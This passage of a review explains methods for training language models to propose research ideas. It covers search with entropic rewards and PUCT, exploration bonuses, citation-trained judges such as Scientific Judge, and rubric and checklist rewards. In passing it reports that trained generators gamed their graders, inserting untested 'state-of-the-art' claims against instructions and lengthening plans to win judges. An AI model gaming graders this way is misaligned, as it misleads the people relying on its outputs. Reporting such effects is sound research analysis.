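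For the five digit-reading ideas, this rule gives a β of about 0.72 per percentage point of accuracy. Each idea's advantage is then exp(βR) divided by the group's average exp(βR), minus 1.

| Idea | Accuracy | GRPO advantage | Entropic advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rotated copies | 94% | +1.5 | +2.53 |
| Average of five copies | 92% | +0.5 | −0.17 |
| Longer training | 91% | 0 | −0.60 |
| Smudged images removed | 90% | −0.5 | −0.81 |
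| Pen strokes | 88% | −1.5 | −0.95 |

GRPO reinforces both above-average ideas, while the entropic objective reinforces only the winner. TTT-Discover compares each attempt with an average that excludes it, which makes the winner's advantage even larger in such a small group. As with GRPO, shrinking all the differences by the same factor would leave the advantages unchanged, because β would rise to compensate. This keeps training going when only small improvements remain, but it carries the same risk of amplifying chance differences.

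### Choosing where to start

The entropic objective still discourages the pen strokes, which may have needed more work. Whether such an idea gets another chance depends on which earlier solutions the system builds on. TTT-Discover chooses them with a version of PUCT, a rule that Google DeepMind's AlphaZero used to explore moves in board games. Each stored solution gets a priority:

priority = Q + c × range × P × √(1 + T) / (1 + n)

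- Q is the best score that any direct modification of the solution has reached, or the solution's own score if the system hasn't modified it yet.
- P is a share between 0 and 1 that is larger for solutions with higher ranks.
- T counts how many times the system has built on any solution, and n counts how many times it has built on this one or its descendants.
- The range is the gap between the best and worst stored scores, and c is a constant, set to 1.

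Suppose the store holds only the rotated copies at 94%, the averaging at 92% and the pen strokes at 88%, with P equal to 1/2, 1/3 and 1/6. The system has built on the rotated copies eight times, and the best result was also 94%. Their priority is 94 + 6 × 1/2 × 3/9 = 95. The averaging, which the system hasn't tried to improve, gets 92 + 6 × 1/3 × 3 = 98, and the pen strokes get 91, so the system works on the averaging next. If neither of the leading ideas improves, the system first builds on the pen strokes after about 40 attempts in total. In practice, the store keeps only the 1,000 highest-scoring solutions and the initial ones, so it may drop a weak solution before the system builds on it.

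Yuksekgonul and colleagues use the best result for Q, whereas AlphaZero used the average result of a move. They made this change for the same reason that they replaced the average reward.

### How well TTT-Discover works

The researchers trained gpt-oss-120b, an open model from OpenAI, for 50 rounds of 512 attempts on each problem. A run cost about $500. They also drew the same number of independent samples, 25,600, from the untrained model.

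| Problem | Best earlier result | Best of 25,600 samples | TTT-Discover |
|---|---|---|---|
| Erdős minimum overlap, a problem about dividing whole numbers into two sets (lower is better) | 0.380924 | 0.380906 | 0.380876 |
| The curve problem from AlphaEvolve (lower is better) | 1.50314 | 1.51004 | 1.50287 |
| The second curve problem (higher is better) | 0.9610 | 0.9344 | 0.9591 |
| TriMul, a calculation used in predicting protein structures, in microseconds on an H100 processor (lower is better) | 1,371 | 5,390 | 1,161 |
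| A programming contest about designing a fishing net (higher is better) | 566,997 | 554,171 | 567,062 |
| Removing noise from measurements of gene activity (higher is better) | 0.64 | 0.62 | 0.71 |

TTT-Discover set a new record on five of these six problems. In a second past programming contest, its program would have come first. The system also matched the best known circle packings, but did not beat the best human code for another processor task. Training contributed little to some of the records. On the Erdős problem, independent sampling alone beat the previous record, set by AlphaEvolve. In the fishing-net contest, the system started from another AI system's program, which would have placed fifth. Eric Sun of MIT, who reviewed the gene-activity result, cautioned that better scores on such measures may not lead to new biological insight.

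To find out which part of the method mattered, the researchers removed or replaced parts of it on the TriMul task.

| Training objective | Starting point | Best time (microseconds) |
|---|---|---|
| No training | From scratch | 5,352 |
| Average reward | From scratch | 5,329 |
| Entropic, adaptive β | From scratch | 5,274 |
| No training | Chosen by PUCT | 2,061 |
| Average reward | Chosen by PUCT | 1,986 |
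| Entropic, β fixed at 2 | Chosen by PUCT | 1,484 |
| Entropic, adaptive β | Chosen by PUCT | 1,203 |

Building on earlier solutions made the biggest difference, cutting the time by more than 60% without any training. Training on the entropic objective barely reduced the time when every attempt started from scratch. With PUCT in place, training on the average reward cut the time by another 4%, and training on the entropic objective cut it by 42%. This is good evidence that the choice of objective matters, but it comes from one task, and the researchers note that more tuning might have helped the weaker versions. The method also needs continuous scores, so it can't yet handle problems where an answer is either right or wrong.

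### Is it necessary to change the weights?

*Can Test-Time Memory Evolution Outperform Test-Time Training for Scientific Discovery?* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) keeps TTT-Discover's search but replaces the training with written notes. Every few rounds, the model summarizes which coding mistakes to avoid and which changes raised the score. Later prompts include these notes, and the model's weights never change.

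On the curve problem, gpt-oss-120b reached 1.50597 with neither training nor notes, 1.50287 with training and 1.50275 with notes. Notes also gave better results than training on the other four mathematical problems, and took about 83% to 85% less computation in the efficiency tests. The margins are small, and Liu and colleagues took the training results from the original papers instead of repeating the runs. With the smaller Qwen3-8B, the search did as well on the curve problem without training as with it. For these problems, much of the benefit of training seems to be achievable with less computation.

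When one model both devises and programs a solution, a good idea with a bug in its code gets a bad score. In *Evolving in Thought Space*, Jiang, Qu and colleagues (2026) therefore trained only a small model that proposed changes in words, while a larger model with fixed weights wrote the code. They kept the entropic objective and PUCT. On a task about packing irregular shapes, scored from 0 to 100, the system reached 91.89, compared with 84.85 without training the small model. On TriMul, training saved only 2.5%.

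When the small model had to write the complete programs itself, the packing score fell to 41.63. This comparison provides little evidence about where training works best, because the 8-billion-parameter model is also a much weaker programmer than the large one. Separating ideas from code doesn't prevent collapse on its own. Si and colleagues also trained only the idea generator, but they still gave failed implementations a reward of 0.

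### Bonuses for exploring

The entropic objective changes which solutions the model converges on but doesn't stop it from converging. In *Epistemic Uncertainty for Test-Time Discovery*, Riaz, Umer and colleagues (2026) found that in small runs of TTT-Discover on four mathematical problems, a single family of methods accounted for 82% to 93% of the valid solutions by the end. They added a bonus for outputs the model is uncertain about.

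A model can be uncertain because several continuations are equally good or because it hasn't learned which one is better. Only the second kind of uncertainty suggests unexplored territory. To separate the two, the researchers trained five adapters, small sets of extra weights that attach to the same model, and measured how much their predictions differed. Suppose there are two adapters and two possible next words. If both adapters give each word a 50% chance, the bonus is zero. If each adapter gives a different word a 100% chance, the bonus is at its highest.

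Because the adapters learn from the same outputs, they soon become nearly identical. In a test without a term to keep them apart, their disagreement almost vanished within two rounds, and so did the bonus.

| Problem | Best score without the bonus | Best score with it | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| The curve problem (as 1 / ratio) | 0.6381 | 0.6406 | +0.4% |
| The second curve problem | 0.8532 | 0.8563 | +0.4% |
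| Circle packing | 2.6302 | 2.6359 | +0.2% |
| Erdős minimum overlap (as 1 / bound) | 2.6174 | 2.6167 | −0.03% |

The effect on variety was much larger. The researchers measured it in bits, where 0 means every solution belongs to one family and 1 is the value for two equally common families. Runs with the bonus finished at 1.1 to 1.7 bits, and runs without it finished at 0.5 to 0.7. Each result comes from a single run with 384 attempts, so the small differences in the best score may be due to chance. The runs were also too short to compete with the records on the curve problems. A score of 0.6406 corresponds to a ratio of 1.561, while TTT-Discover reached 1.505 with the same 8-billion-parameter model and 25,600 attempts.

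CURIO uses surprise instead of disagreement. Feng, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *CURIO*, trained a small network to predict how the idea generator's internal state will change after each word or piece of a word. When the generator picks something other than its most likely choice, and the prediction is worse than usual, that choice earns a bonus. The bonus shrinks as training goes on. The researchers compared averages over three runs with and without it. With their largest model, which has 235 billion parameters, the results were:

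| Problem | Without the bonus | With the bonus | Improvement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Erdős minimum overlap (lower is better) | 0.380918 | 0.380880 | 0.01% |
| The curve problem (lower is better) | 1.50376 | 1.50315 | 0.04% |
| The second curve problem (higher is better) | 0.9562 | 0.9588 | 0.3% |
| Circle packing (higher is better) | 2.63598 | 2.63598 | None |
| Constructing Hadamard matrices (higher is better) | 0.7846 | 0.9284 | 18.3% |
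| Gene-activity noise, first dataset (higher is better) | 0.7011 | 0.7156 | 2.1% |

The matrix result is an outlier even within CURIO's results, since two smaller models gained only 3% to 4% on the same problem. On gene-activity noise, the smallest model gained 10.8% on a second dataset, while the other five comparisons showed gains of 2% to 3%. Tiny gains can still matter for records. The 0.01% gain on the Erdős problem is nearly as large as TTT-Discover's lead over AlphaEvolve. But Feng and colleagues don't report how much results vary between runs, so it's hard to know whether such a difference would appear again. For most tasks, they also chose the strength of the bonus by trying several values on those same tasks, and the strongest setting did worse than no bonus on some of them.

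CURIO's programs were more varied too, but only by a measure that compares their length, number of lines and characters. Two programs can differ in all of these and still use the same method.

### Protecting whole families of ideas

A model's ideas can collapse onto a few methods while their wording stays varied. In *REI*, Zou, Feng and colleagues (2026) trained an idea generator on the history of code changes in software projects, using a reward model that predicts which changes will succeed. During GRPO training, measures of variety in wording changed by only 2% to 8%, while measures of variety in the underlying methods changed by 18% to 29% as a few families of methods became dominant. This may be why the word-sharing penalty that Si and colleagues tried did so little to improve their scores.

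A more accurate reward model made the collapse worse. Zou and colleagues compared reward models with pairwise accuracies of 55%, 67% and 83%. After training, the most common family made up 49.1%, 58.8% and 62.5% of the ideas, respectively. A more accurate model ranks the families more consistently, so the leading family wins more reliably and grows faster. In recommender systems, for example, a change to the training formula often raises the score immediately, while a new way to represent users' interests may need several rounds of work before it does.

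Their remedy, SPOD, corrects for the average score of each family. A language model sorts the ideas into families by method, and the system lowers scores in families that usually do well and raises them in families that usually do badly. The best idea from each family in a group keeps its original score. Suppose the correction for the rotation family is 1 point, and the group contains rotated copies at 94% and rotated and stretched copies at 93%. The first stays at 94% and the second drops to 92%. The generator can still learn from the best rotation idea, but it gains less from producing more rotation ideas.

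Zou and colleagues tested the ideas by implementing them in an industrial recommender system.

| Source of ideas | First idea succeeded | At least one of three succeeded |
|---|---|---|
| Human experts | 32% | 49% |
| GPT-5.5 | 31% | 46% |
| REI without SPOD | 68% | 79% |
| REI with SPOD | 69% | 83% |

Most of REI's lead comes from learning from past code changes. SPOD adds 1 point for a single idea and 4 points for three. This fits its purpose of increasing variety, which only helps when someone tries more than one idea.

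Changing what counts as success may also help. *Learning the ARTS of Search for Automated Discovery* (2026) compared training rewards on three tasks, using a scale where 0 is the starting program and 1 is the best human result. Rewarding every idea that beat the starting program produced an average score of 0.210. Giving the full reward only to ideas at or above the 70th percentile of results so far produced an average of 1.033. With a moving threshold, a safe idea stops earning the full reward once better ones become common. However, the second scheme also penalized poor results, so the threshold may not account for all of the improvement.

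A more radical option is to stop maximizing reward. *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026), a survey, describes FlowRL, which trains a model to produce outputs in proportion to their rewards. If two kinds of idea reliably score 0.6 and 0.5, a model that maximizes the average reward will eventually propose only the first, while a model that matches the rewards will propose them in a ratio of 6 to 5. The second model keeps producing both kinds, but almost half of its ideas are of the weaker kind.

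Searches can lose variety even when the model's weights don't change. *Initialization Improves LLM-Driven Discovery* (2026) found that high-scoring searches with fixed models eventually narrowed to similar programs. Measures such as removing duplicates generally made the programs more varied but didn't consistently improve scores.

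## Can a model learn from citations which ideas will matter?

Testing an idea can produce a score within hours, but only if a computer can run the test. In most research, other scientists decide over years which ideas were useful, and their citations partly record those decisions. The record covers millions of papers, so a reward model can learn from it without anyone writing new labels.

Tong and colleagues trained a reward model, Scientific Judge, to predict which of two papers has more citations. They then used its predictions to train an idea generator, Scientific Thinker. They call this approach reinforcement learning from community feedback.

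### Turning citation counts into pairs

Older papers have had more time to collect citations, and some fields cite far more than others. To account for both, Tong and colleagues started from 2.1 million arXiv papers that appeared by the end of 2024 and paired papers from the same subcategory with similar dates. They kept a pair for training only if the more cited paper led by at least 8 citations and by at least 30% of its own citation count. For the main test, they raised these thresholds to 32 citations and 50%.

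| Citations of the two papers | Lead | Lead as a share of the higher count | Used for training? | Used in the main test? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 and 2 | 8 | 80% | Yes | No |
| 100 and 75 | 25 | 25% | No | No |
| 100 and 60 | 40 | 40% | Yes | No |
| 100 and 40 | 60 | 60% | Yes | Yes |

The training rules produced 720,341 pairs. About 83% come from physics and 10% from computer science. The same paper can appear in several pairs.

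### Training Scientific Judge

Scientific Judge reads the titles, abstracts and publication dates of two papers, writes out its reasoning, and answers A or B. A Bradley-Terry model would instead give each paper its own score. Tong and colleagues trained Scientific Judge with GRPO, using eight attempts at each pair and a reward of 1 for the right answer and 0 for the wrong one. If six of the eight attempts are right, the mean reward is 0.75 and the standard deviation is 0.43, so each right answer gets an advantage of +0.58 and each wrong answer gets −1.73. The reward depends only on the final letter, so bad reasoning that leads to the right answer gets the same reward as good reasoning that does.

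Language models often favour a text because of its position in the prompt, so in testing the researchers presented each pair in both orders and counted a prediction as correct only if the judge chose the right paper both times. One pair contained a new benchmark for image classifiers and an overview of YOLOv11, a popular program for detecting objects in images. The smaller, 4-billion-parameter judge chose whichever paper came second, so it got no credit, although its first answer, the YOLOv11 overview, was correct.

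Under this rule, a model that always picks the second paper scores 0%, and one that flips a coin each time scores 25% on average. Low scores before training can therefore reflect inconsistency as well as poor judgement. A model with 1.5 billion parameters scored 5.3% before training and 61.9% after. Much of that gain must come from choosing the same paper in both orders. The larger models probably gained some accuracy the same way, but the scores don't show how much.

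### How well it predicts

Scientific Judge's main version started from Qwen3-30B, an open model with 30 billion parameters. Training raised its accuracy on the main test from 69.7% to 82.7%. GPT-5.4 Thinking, a much stronger general model, scored 81.6%. The difference of 11 pairs out of 1,000 is too small to show which is better, but matching such a model is still a considerable result for a small one. The 4-billion-parameter judge improved from 58.1% to 77.3%. Accuracy also rose steadily with more training data.

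The researchers then tried the 30-billion-parameter judge on less familiar material:

| Test | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Papers from 2025 (904 pairs) | 71.7% | 83.1% |
| Papers from September to December 2025 only (194 pairs) | 69.6% | 81.4% |
| Physics papers, after training on computer science only | 64.4% | 70.9% |
| Biology preprints (160 pairs) | 65.0% | 70.6% |
| Conference review scores instead of citations (611 pairs) | 76.8% | 88.5% |
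| Online attention instead of citations (599 pairs) | 78.1% | 86.3% |

The tests on later papers matter most, because a language model's training data may already show how older ones fared. In one pair from the main test, the judge compared Open3D, a software library from 2018, with a method for processing three-dimensional scans. Its reasoning mentioned that Open3D had over 10,000 citations. If that figure was in its training data, the judge could choose between the two without predicting anything.

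The papers from September to December 2025 appeared after the base model was released, so its original training can't have included them. The judge's 81.4% accuracy on these pairs is therefore good evidence of prediction rather than memory. However, the researchers used citation counts from July 2026, so these papers had at most 11 months to collect citations. The judge can evidently predict early popularity, but its ability to predict influence over ten or twenty years is much less certain, because the model may remember what happened to any paper old enough to test it.

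The result on review scores is weaker than it looks because Tong and colleagues kept only the top and bottom 10% of submissions by rating and dropped many papers on which the reviewers disagreed. The median gap within a pair was 6.1 points on a ten-point scale. A laboratory choosing among its own promising ideas has to compare ideas that are much closer in quality. On an outside benchmark, Xin and colleagues measured 60.6% accuracy on citation pairs and only 51.6% on accepted and rejected submissions.

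Two further tests checked whether the judge merely recognizes famous groups and fashionable topics. One used 541 pairs of papers that shared a computer science professor as an author, a subcategory and a three-month period. The other used 245 pairs that a text-similarity model rated as close in meaning. Training improved accuracy by 8.3 to 11.8 points across both tests and both sizes of judge, so the professor's reputation and the broad topic can't account for the whole gain. The tests don't rule out subtler cues, since one professor's papers can vary widely in how fashionable they are.

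Citations may be harder to predict within a narrow topic. *TastyBench*, an early-stage project, ranked 38 papers on reinforcement learning for language models by how quickly they gained citations. Leading models predicted this order poorly from summaries of the papers. The sample is small, and none of the models was trained specifically for the task.

### Rewarding ideas by tournament

To train Scientific Thinker, Tong and colleagues gave it the titles and abstracts of 4,000 highly cited papers from the first seven months of 2025. For each paper, the model wrote eight follow-up ideas, each as a title and abstract. The 4-billion-parameter judge compared all 28 pairs of ideas, and each idea's reward was the share of its comparisons that it won.

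Four of the digit-reading ideas make a smaller example. Suppose the judge prefers the pen strokes to everything else, then the rotated copies, then the averaging. The mean win rate is 0.5 and the standard deviation is 0.373, so GRPO gives these advantages:

| Idea | Wins | Win rate | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pen strokes | 3 of 3 | 1 | +1.34 |
| Rotated copies | 2 of 3 | 2/3 | +0.45 |
| Average of five copies | 1 of 3 | 1/3 | −0.45 |
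| Longer training | 0 of 3 | 0 | −1.34 |

The win rates would be the same whether all four ideas were brilliant or all four were useless. Every comparison has one winner and one loser, so the average win rate is always one half. GRPO ignores a group's average reward whatever the reward is, but with a measured score such as accuracy, the laboratory can still track that average from one round to the next. Because a tournament's average is fixed, the laboratory needs a separate evaluation to find out whether the ideas are improving.

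A tournament also doesn't record how much better one idea is than another. The table would stay the same even if the pen-stroke idea would transform the field and the other three ideas were nearly equal.

Inconsistent verdicts change the pattern. Suppose the pen strokes beat the rotated copies, the rotated copies beat the averaging, and the averaging beats the pen strokes, while longer training still loses to all three. The first three each have a win rate of 2/3 and an advantage of +0.58, while longer training has an advantage of −1.73. The generator learns to avoid longer training but not which of the other three ideas is best.

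Accepting these losses means nobody has to define a score of 7 out of 10 or keep its meaning stable throughout training.

### Did the ideas improve?

Tong and colleagues had Scientific Thinker and the same model before training each write an idea for 200 other papers from the same months. For each paper, three language models (GPT-5.2, GLM-5 and Gemini 3 Pro) voted on which of the two ideas would have more impact. The 30-billion-parameter Scientific Thinker won 81.5% of the time, and 83.0% on papers from later in 2025. Its average win rate against ideas written by the three voting models was 54.2%, up from 30.3% before training. Nobody carried out any of the ideas.

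The researchers also repeated the training with the 4-billion-parameter model as it was before it learned from any citation data. The comparison helps show how much of the improvement came from citations.

| Judge used to train the 30-billion-parameter generator | Win rate, papers from the same months | Win rate, later papers |
|---|---|---|
| Without citation training | 73.0% | 70.5% |
| With citation training (Scientific Judge) | 81.5% | 83.0% |

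An even contest would give 50%, so most of the gain appeared without citation training. The generator may have learned mainly to write ideas that language models in general rate highly. Citation training added 8.5 points in one test and 12.5 in the other.

The evaluation also closely resembles the training, because the panel received the same prompt as the reward model, an instruction to pick the paper with the higher citation count. Tong and colleagues defend the panel by noting that it picked the more cited paper in 84.4% of the pairs from their benchmark. But those pairs contain real papers, whose abstracts report real results, while Scientific Thinker's abstracts describe experiments that nobody has run. One of them, about financial reasoning, includes the claim that the proposed system "reduces reasoning errors compared to static models". In a real abstract, such a claim is evidence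 that the idea worked, but a generator can add it to any idea, whether or not it has been tested. The untrained model wrote such claims too, so they don't explain the difference between the two models, but they make the panel's accuracy on real papers a poor guide to its accuracy on generated ideas.

### Predicting impact for a given goal

*Learning to Ideate for Scientific Impact* (Kale, Garikaparthi and Patwardhan, ICML 2026) tried to remove results from the data. It used a language model to extract a research goal and an idea from each of about 100,000 computer science papers, with instructions to leave out findings and claims of superiority. It then sorted the papers into five classes by citations per year, from at most about one citation every three years in the lowest class to 40 or more a year in the highest.

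The classes are nearly equal in size, so guessing would be right about 20% of the time. The reward model, which started from an 8-billion-parameter model, predicted the exact class 48.0% of the time, compared with 27.7% for GPT-5 without special training. The reward model's prediction was within one class of the right answer in 90.6% of cases.

Kale and colleagues turned the five classes into rewards of 0, 1.25, 2.5, 3.75 and 5 to train a generator with GRPO. Because the scale is fixed, a group of good ideas scores higher than a group of bad ones, and the average reward can rise during training. But the scale is also coarse. If all four ideas in a group fall into the middle class, they all get 2.5 and the group provides no learning signal, whereas a tournament would still rank them.

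Kale and colleagues object that Tong and colleagues compare papers with different goals, which lets the judge rely on popular topics or on the wording of results in an abstract. Kale and colleagues' reward model takes both the goal and the idea as input. But their simpler experiments suggest that the goal provides much of the information. A basic classifier using only word frequencies reached 34.5% from the goal alone, 35.6% from the idea alone and 36.2% from both.

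Each paper in their data also supplies only one idea for its goal, so the reward model isn't trained on both a successful and an unsuccessful approach to the same problem. During GRPO training, every idea in a group shares a goal, so any reward that comes from the goal alone cancels out. The training signal then depends on differences between ideas for the same goal, which the data cover least. Scientific Thinker has the opposite problem, because its prompt lets it leave the original paper's topic and it can raise its reward by moving to a more popular one.

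### Avoiding a circular evaluation

A higher grade from the reward model that trained a generator would show only that training had raised the score. To reduce this circularity, Kale and colleagues trained the reward model and the generator on separate halves of their set of papers, which makes it harder for the generator to exploit anything the reward model has memorized. They used different models to evaluate the generator, on 7,472 goals from papers that neither the generator nor the reward model had trained on. Each evaluator saw the generated idea alongside the real paper's idea and citation class, and judged whether the generated idea was at least comparable in expected impact.

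| Evaluator | Untrained generator | After learning to imitate real ideas | After reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 32.7% | 27.3% | 50.6% |
| GPT-4.1 | 52.6% | 59.5% | 81.8% |
| GPT-5.1 | 3.5% | 4.8% | 19.9% |
| Majority of the three | 30.7% | 26.6% | 51.7% |

All three evaluators approved more ideas after reinforcement learning, but GPT-4.1 approved four times as many as GPT-5.1. The ranking of the three generators is therefore more trustworthy than any claim that half of the ideas match published work. Kale and colleagues also report scores that give extra weight to success against highly cited papers. Some of these scores, including the majority score, are below the minimum their formula can give for the number of approved ideas, so the unweighted percentages are a safer guide.

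Comparing each idea with a real one gives the evaluators a useful reference point, but their verdicts are still opinions. On the earlier test of predicting citation classes, GPT-4o was right 23.9% of the time, barely better than guessing. The evaluators may also have favored confident writing. Before reinforcement learning, the generator proposed a plausible method for detecting fake faces. Afterwards, its idea for the same goal included a claim of "state-of-the-art performance on two benchmark datasets", even though the prompt forbade such claims and no experiment had been run.

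### What citations measure and miss

Researchers often cite a paper because its idea was useful, but fashion and fame also affect citations. In one of Tong and colleagues' examples, the judge correctly predicted that a report on the language model Kimi k1.5 would gain more citations than a paper with computer-checked proofs about learning systems. They praise it for following the community's interests "rather than overvaluing technical rigor in a niche subfield". This is the right behaviour for predicting citations, but a laboratory that wants to find important, neglected problems would need a different scorer.

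A judge can still recognise a famous product when the authors' names are hidden. When comparing a report on Google's Gemini 2.5 with a paper on extracting information from documents, the judge correctly favoured Gemini, partly for its "brand power". A generator can't give its ideas Google's reputation, but it can learn to imitate the style of papers that had it. Citations also reward kinds of usefulness other than new ideas. The YOLOv11 paper in the earlier example was an overview of an existing program, but it gained more citations than the paper with a new method and benchmark. Kale and colleagues removed 32,000 reviews and surveys from their data to reduce this problem.

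Late recognition is harder to correct. Suppose paper A gets 30 citations in its first year and 2 a year after that, while paper B gets 5 a year for five years and then 20 a year.

| | Paper A | Paper B |
|---|---|---|
| Citations after 3 years | 34 | 15 |
| Citations after 10 years | 48 | 125 |

Tong and colleagues define potential impact as the citations a paper can expect over an unlimited future, and by that definition B has more. If they had collected the counts after three years, their rules would have accepted this pair and the judge would have learned to prefer A. Dividing by age, as Kale and colleagues do, doesn't solve the problem. After three years, both papers would be in the middle class, and A would drop to the class below only later.

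Both teams acknowledge these weaknesses. Tong and colleagues suggest modelling how citations develop over time, and say that their tests with matched authors and topics reduce the influence of reputation and fashion but don't remove every bias. Kale and colleagues call citations a noisy signal that may reflect popularity and institutional advantage. They warn that people could use such generators to produce ideas that attract more attention but have less scientific value, and don't regard the generators as a substitute for scientific judgement.

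*Reinforcing Agentic Creativity in Scientific Ideation with Night Science* (2026) used Scientific Judge to compare generated research proposals with reconstructed proposals to the US National Science Foundation, although Scientific Judge was trained on the abstracts of finished papers. If funders relied on such models, topics that scored well would receive more money and probably more citations, and the next reward model would learn from those citations. *Automating Pursuitworthiness* (2026), a philosophy paper, raises the broader question of whether predictive systems should set the agenda of science.

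## How are ideas graded by rubrics, checklists and debate?

A paper's text often shows what made its approach sound, while its citation count shows only how much attention the whole paper received. The text describes a problem, the constraints on solving it and the precautions a good solution needed. A language model can turn these into a list of requirements, and a grader can check new proposals against the list. Grading this way doesn't require running an experiment or waiting for citations, so it also works for medical studies, where trial and error would be unsafe.

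In *Training AI Co-Scientists Using Rubric Rewards*, Goel, Hazra and colleagues (2025) used rubric rewards to train a model to write research plans. A human researcher supplies the goal and judges its value, so the reward measures only how well a plan serves that goal.

### From a paper to a score

For each paper, the language model Llama-4-Maverick wrote up to three research goals. Each goal came with 15 requirements and a reference solution that summarized what the paper did. Claude-4-Sonnet then cut each list to 10 requirements and kept the best goal from each paper. The machine-learning part of the data has 6,872 goals for training.

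One goal in the test set is to design an automatic way of improving the documentation that language models read when they use software tools. Suppose a plan proposes to try each tool on generated requests, have a model rewrite the documentation after every failure, and stop after five rounds. A grader might mark it like this:

| Requirement (shortened) | Problem found | Pass? |
|---|---|---|
| Runs without manual work | None | Yes |
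| Revises repeatedly, using feedback from tool use | None | Yes |
| Fixes inconsistent, incomplete and inaccurate documentation | None | Yes |
| Scales to many tools at reasonable cost | Five full rounds even for simple tools | No |
| Keeps up as the tools change | Not covered | No |
| Learns by trial and error | None | Yes |
| Explores a wide variety of uses | Promises variety but gives no method | No |
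| Stops when further revisions no longer help | Always runs five rounds | No |
| Handles complex inputs and sources of error | None | Yes |
| Works with different language models | None | Yes |

Six of the ten items pass, so the plan scores 0.6. The full formula is:

reward = (items passed / all items) − penalty

The penalty is 1 if the plan is longer than 750 words or isn't enclosed in the required markers, and 0 otherwise. Without a length limit, the model learned to write much longer plans, which cover more items and get higher scores from language-model judges. An 800-word version of this plan would get −0.4. GRPO then compares the scores of eight plans for the same goal.

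The first five requirements repeat constraints stated in the goal. The last five come from the paper, and the generator never sees them.

A plan passes an item only if the relevant part also satisfies seven general guidelines. It has to meet the requirement fully, explain how, avoid serious flaws, justify its choices, use resources efficiently, raise no ethical problems and fit the rest of the plan. This is why the promise of variety fails in the example. When Claude-4-Sonnet graded plans from a 4-billion-parameter generator, it passed 29.7% of items after the generator was trained with the full method, 19.8% after training without the general guidelines and 20.9% after training without the goal-specific items. Claude graded with the full method, which favours the version trained on it. But when language models chose the better of two plans, they also preferred the full version to the two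 reduced versions, by 69% to 31% and 63% to 37%.

### Why grading can be easier than planning

The grader is a frozen copy of the generator, Qwen3-30B, as it was before training. The model can teach itself to write better plans because the rubric gives the grader information that the generator lacks. For the eighth item, the generator has to work out without the rubric that endless revision could make the documentation worse, while the grader only has to check whether the plan has a sensible stopping rule. Even when a 4-billion-parameter model graded its own plans, the share of items they passed rose from 12.0% to 21.7%, according to Claude.

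This advantage applies only to what the rubric contains. The grader can easily check whether a plan has a stopping rule, but it still has to judge whether the rule would work. It was particularly poor at judging cost. Its grades for the plans' efficiency rose during training, while Claude's fell. The overall grades also diverged after about 120 training steps, so the team used the model from step 100.

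### What the experts preferred

Twenty-five machine-learning experts compared plans from the trained and untrained models for 100 goals. Three experts judged each goal, with 45 minutes per comparison. They preferred the trained model's plan 70% of the time, and its plans scored an average of 7.89 out of 10, compared with 7.31 for the untrained model's.

| Criterion | Trained model preferred |
|---|---|
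| Meets the stated requirements | 77.1% |
| Investigates the question soundly | 72.5% |
| Would probably lead to better results | 73.4% |
| Is clear to carry out | 43.7% |
| Avoids needless complexity | 36.4% |

The trained model's plans were more thorough but also more complicated, as expected when the grader doesn't account for cost. Nobody carried out the plans, so the improvement in likely results is a prediction.

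All three experts preferred the trained model on 31 goals and the untrained one on 2. These counts add little to the 70% preference, because if each expert had independently had a 70% chance of choosing the trained model, about 34 goals would have been unanimous for it and 3 against. The experts therefore preferred the trained model overall, but showed little agreement on which goals it handled better. In the later ICML version of *Training AI Co-Scientists Using Rubric Rewards*, experts also preferred the trained model's plans to those of Grok-4-Thinking, a much larger model, for 59.6% of goals.

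Goel and colleagues used three language models to grade plans in medicine and in recent preprints from several sciences. The graders' rubric scores showed relative improvements of 12% to 22%, but their direct preferences were less consistent. On medical goals, Gemini-2.5-Pro preferred the trained model's plan 69% of the time and GPT-5-Thinking 61%, but Claude-4-Sonnet only 29%. Claude's result may not mean much, since it matched the experts' majority on machine-learning plans only 50% of the time, compared with 75% for GPT-5-Thinking. Still, the evidence for better plans is much weaker in medicine than in machine learning.

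### Separate rewards for separate qualities

A rubric score doesn't show which items a plan failed. LDC, from December 2024, uses separate reward models to score novelty, feasibility and effectiveness. Li and colleagues used these rewards to train the generator together with three controllers, each a set of extra weights that pushes its writing towards one quality. A user can turn each controller up or down. The system can also adjust them from sentence to sentence, for example to favour novelty in the method and feasibility in the experiment plan.

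Raising the novelty setting from 1 to 4 increased the novelty score from 6.4 to 7.3 out of 10 and reduced feasibility from 6.1 to 4.9. A laboratory can choose how much feasibility to trade for novelty based on its budget.

GPT-4 graded the ideas after looking up related papers, and 15 experts rated ideas based on 30 papers. The experts gave the best version 5.8 overall, compared with 5.4 for the same base model trained with reinforcement learning but without controllers. Each rating took about three minutes, so the ratings are closer to first impressions than the judgements in Goel and colleagues' study are. The effectiveness scores used for training rest mainly on papers' experimental results, which a new idea doesn't have yet.

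### Checklists with written feedback

A generator can infer from a score of 0.6 that a plan needs work, but not what to change. *EvoIdeator* (2026) adds written corrections to the scores. A language-model judge checks every idea against the same nine items. Five are primary: grounding in earlier work, feasibility, a clear problem, a plan for risks and a method that can test the claim. The other four are layout, writing, innovation and length. For each failed item, the judge identifies the faulty passage, explains the problem and suggests an edit. The generator then revises the idea, and its reward is the sum of the scores for all drafts.

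The researchers wanted the primary items to take priority. Under their published formula, an idea that passes at least four primary items gets one point for each of them and nothing for the rest. Any other idea gets a point for every item it passes. This has a perverse effect:

| Primary items passed | Other items passed | Reward |
|---|---|---|
| 3 of 5 | 4 of 4 | 7 |
| 4 of 5 | 4 of 4 | 4 |
| 5 of 5 | 4 of 4 | 5 |

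Fixing a fourth primary problem would lower this idea's reward by three points. The formula could therefore discourage the improvements it was meant to encourage. The trained model's revised ideas passed an average of 3.2 primary items, close to the point where the reward drops.

The evaluation used 96 test cases and no human judges. DeepSeek-V3.2 did the grading. Leaving out layout, which nearly every idea passed, the average numbers of items passed add up as follows:

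| Model | First draft (of 8) | After written feedback (of 8) |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, untrained | 2.45 | 4.34 |
| EvoIdeator, the same model after training | 3.10 | 4.81 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 2.64 | 4.92 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 3.50 | 5.05 |

Feedback helped much more than training. Without it, neither the trained nor the untrained small model improved on its first draft. After feedback, EvoIdeator beat Gemini 3 Flash on four of the five primary items but did worse on feasibility, innovation and length. DeepSeek-V3.2 may have favoured its own ideas. Each model also received feedback on how to satisfy the same checklist that the final grader used, so higher scores may reflect better compliance more than better science.

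### Closeness to a real paper's method

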